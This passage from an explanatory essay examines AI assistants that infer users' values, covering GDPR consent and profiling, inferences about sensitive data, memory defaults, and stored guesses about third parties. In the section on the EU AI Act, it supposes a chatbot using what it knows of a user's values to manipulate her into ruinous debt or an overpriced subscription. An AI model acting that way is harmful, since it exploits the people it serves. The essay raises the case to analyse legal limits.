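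Even if it worked, the method would spare users uncomfortable questions without keeping their values private, because the software would still estimate those values. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this. If nurses object only to the wording of the personal questions, asking about tasks solves the problem. If they object to anyone knowing their values, the researchers admit that hiding the purpose of the task questions would be cheating them. But explaining it might make nurses guard those answers too. The researchers propose an experiment to find out, and recommend letting every user opt out of a tailored interface.

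### Consent and European law

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains models to predict how people want assistants to use memories, warns that a predicted preference is not consent to collect, keep or disclose personal information. For example, an assistant might be 99% sure that Ines would agree to share her step count, but it still wouldn't have her consent.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *profiling* means using automated processing to evaluate aspects of a person, including their preferences, interests and behaviour. A value profile attached to Ines's account fits this definition. The law allows profiling only with a legal basis, and it gives Ines the right to see her data and have errors corrected. (Dash and colleagues' participants used the right of access to obtain their ChatGPT histories.) Stricter rules apply when a fully automated decision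 has legal or similarly serious effects, as when an insurer's system uses a profile to refuse her cover automatically.

The GDPR also gives special protection to data that reveal health, political opinions, sexual orientation, or religious or philosophical beliefs. Companies need explicit consent to process such data unless another exception applies. Inferences can fall under this rule. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could count as processing sensitive data, because it indirectly revealed the person's sexual orientation. Similarly, a high score for tradition might count as sensitive if a company used it to infer that Ines is religious. It is less clear how the rule applies to a score only weakly related to religion.

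Google names consent as its legal basis for Gemini's Memory feature under EU and UK law. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that the setting for using past chats is on by default, though users can turn it off. If that default applied in Europe, it would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act for consent.

Ines can't consent for other people, either. If she tells an assistant about her sister's drinking, it may store a guess about her sister's health or values, and her sister has no account where she can inspect it. The GDPR exempts Ines's own household use of information, but not the company that processes it for her. The assistant may also mix the two people up, since *PersonaMem-v2* found that models had trouble telling whose preferences were whose. It could reduce both problems by storing only what it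 needs to help Ines, such as "don't suggest bars when her sister visits", without the reason.

The EU's AI Act deals with a different danger. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. "Weaponized empathy" could meet these conditions if a chatbot used what it knew of Ines's values to talk her into ruinous debt. Using them to sell her one overpriced subscription probably wouldn't, although consumer law might still forbid it.

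### Descriptions and instructions

One argument for inferring values without asking is that people rarely state them. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) describes stated preferences as precise but sparse, because users may be unwilling to state them, unable to put them into words, or unaware of them. People who do answer may also give answers that make them look good.

*Drift* (2025) offers tentative evidence that people's statements about their values leave a lot out. When GPT-4 Turbo was given the descriptions that people in the PRISM dataset had written of themselves and of how they wanted an AI to behave, it predicted their preferences with only about 57% accuracy. The errors could come from values that people couldn't express, but they could also come from vague descriptions, careless choices or the limits of an older model, so the result is weak support for letting inferences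 overrule what users state.

Asking also lets Ines refuse to have a subject stored or used, and correct a mistake before the assistant acts on it, which even accurate inference cannot do. The assistant needn't ask about every inference to give her these benefits. It could ask once which subjects it may draw conclusions about, make low-stakes guesses within those limits, and show her any conclusion before saving it for repeated use.

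The problems of self-report also matter less when Ines gives an instruction than when she describes herself. If she says "I am a very private person," she may be flattering herself or wrong. But an instruction such as "Never forward my medical letters" is binding whether or not it describes her accurately. Until she changes it, the assistant should not forward the letters, whatever it infers from her phone log about how much she values privacy.
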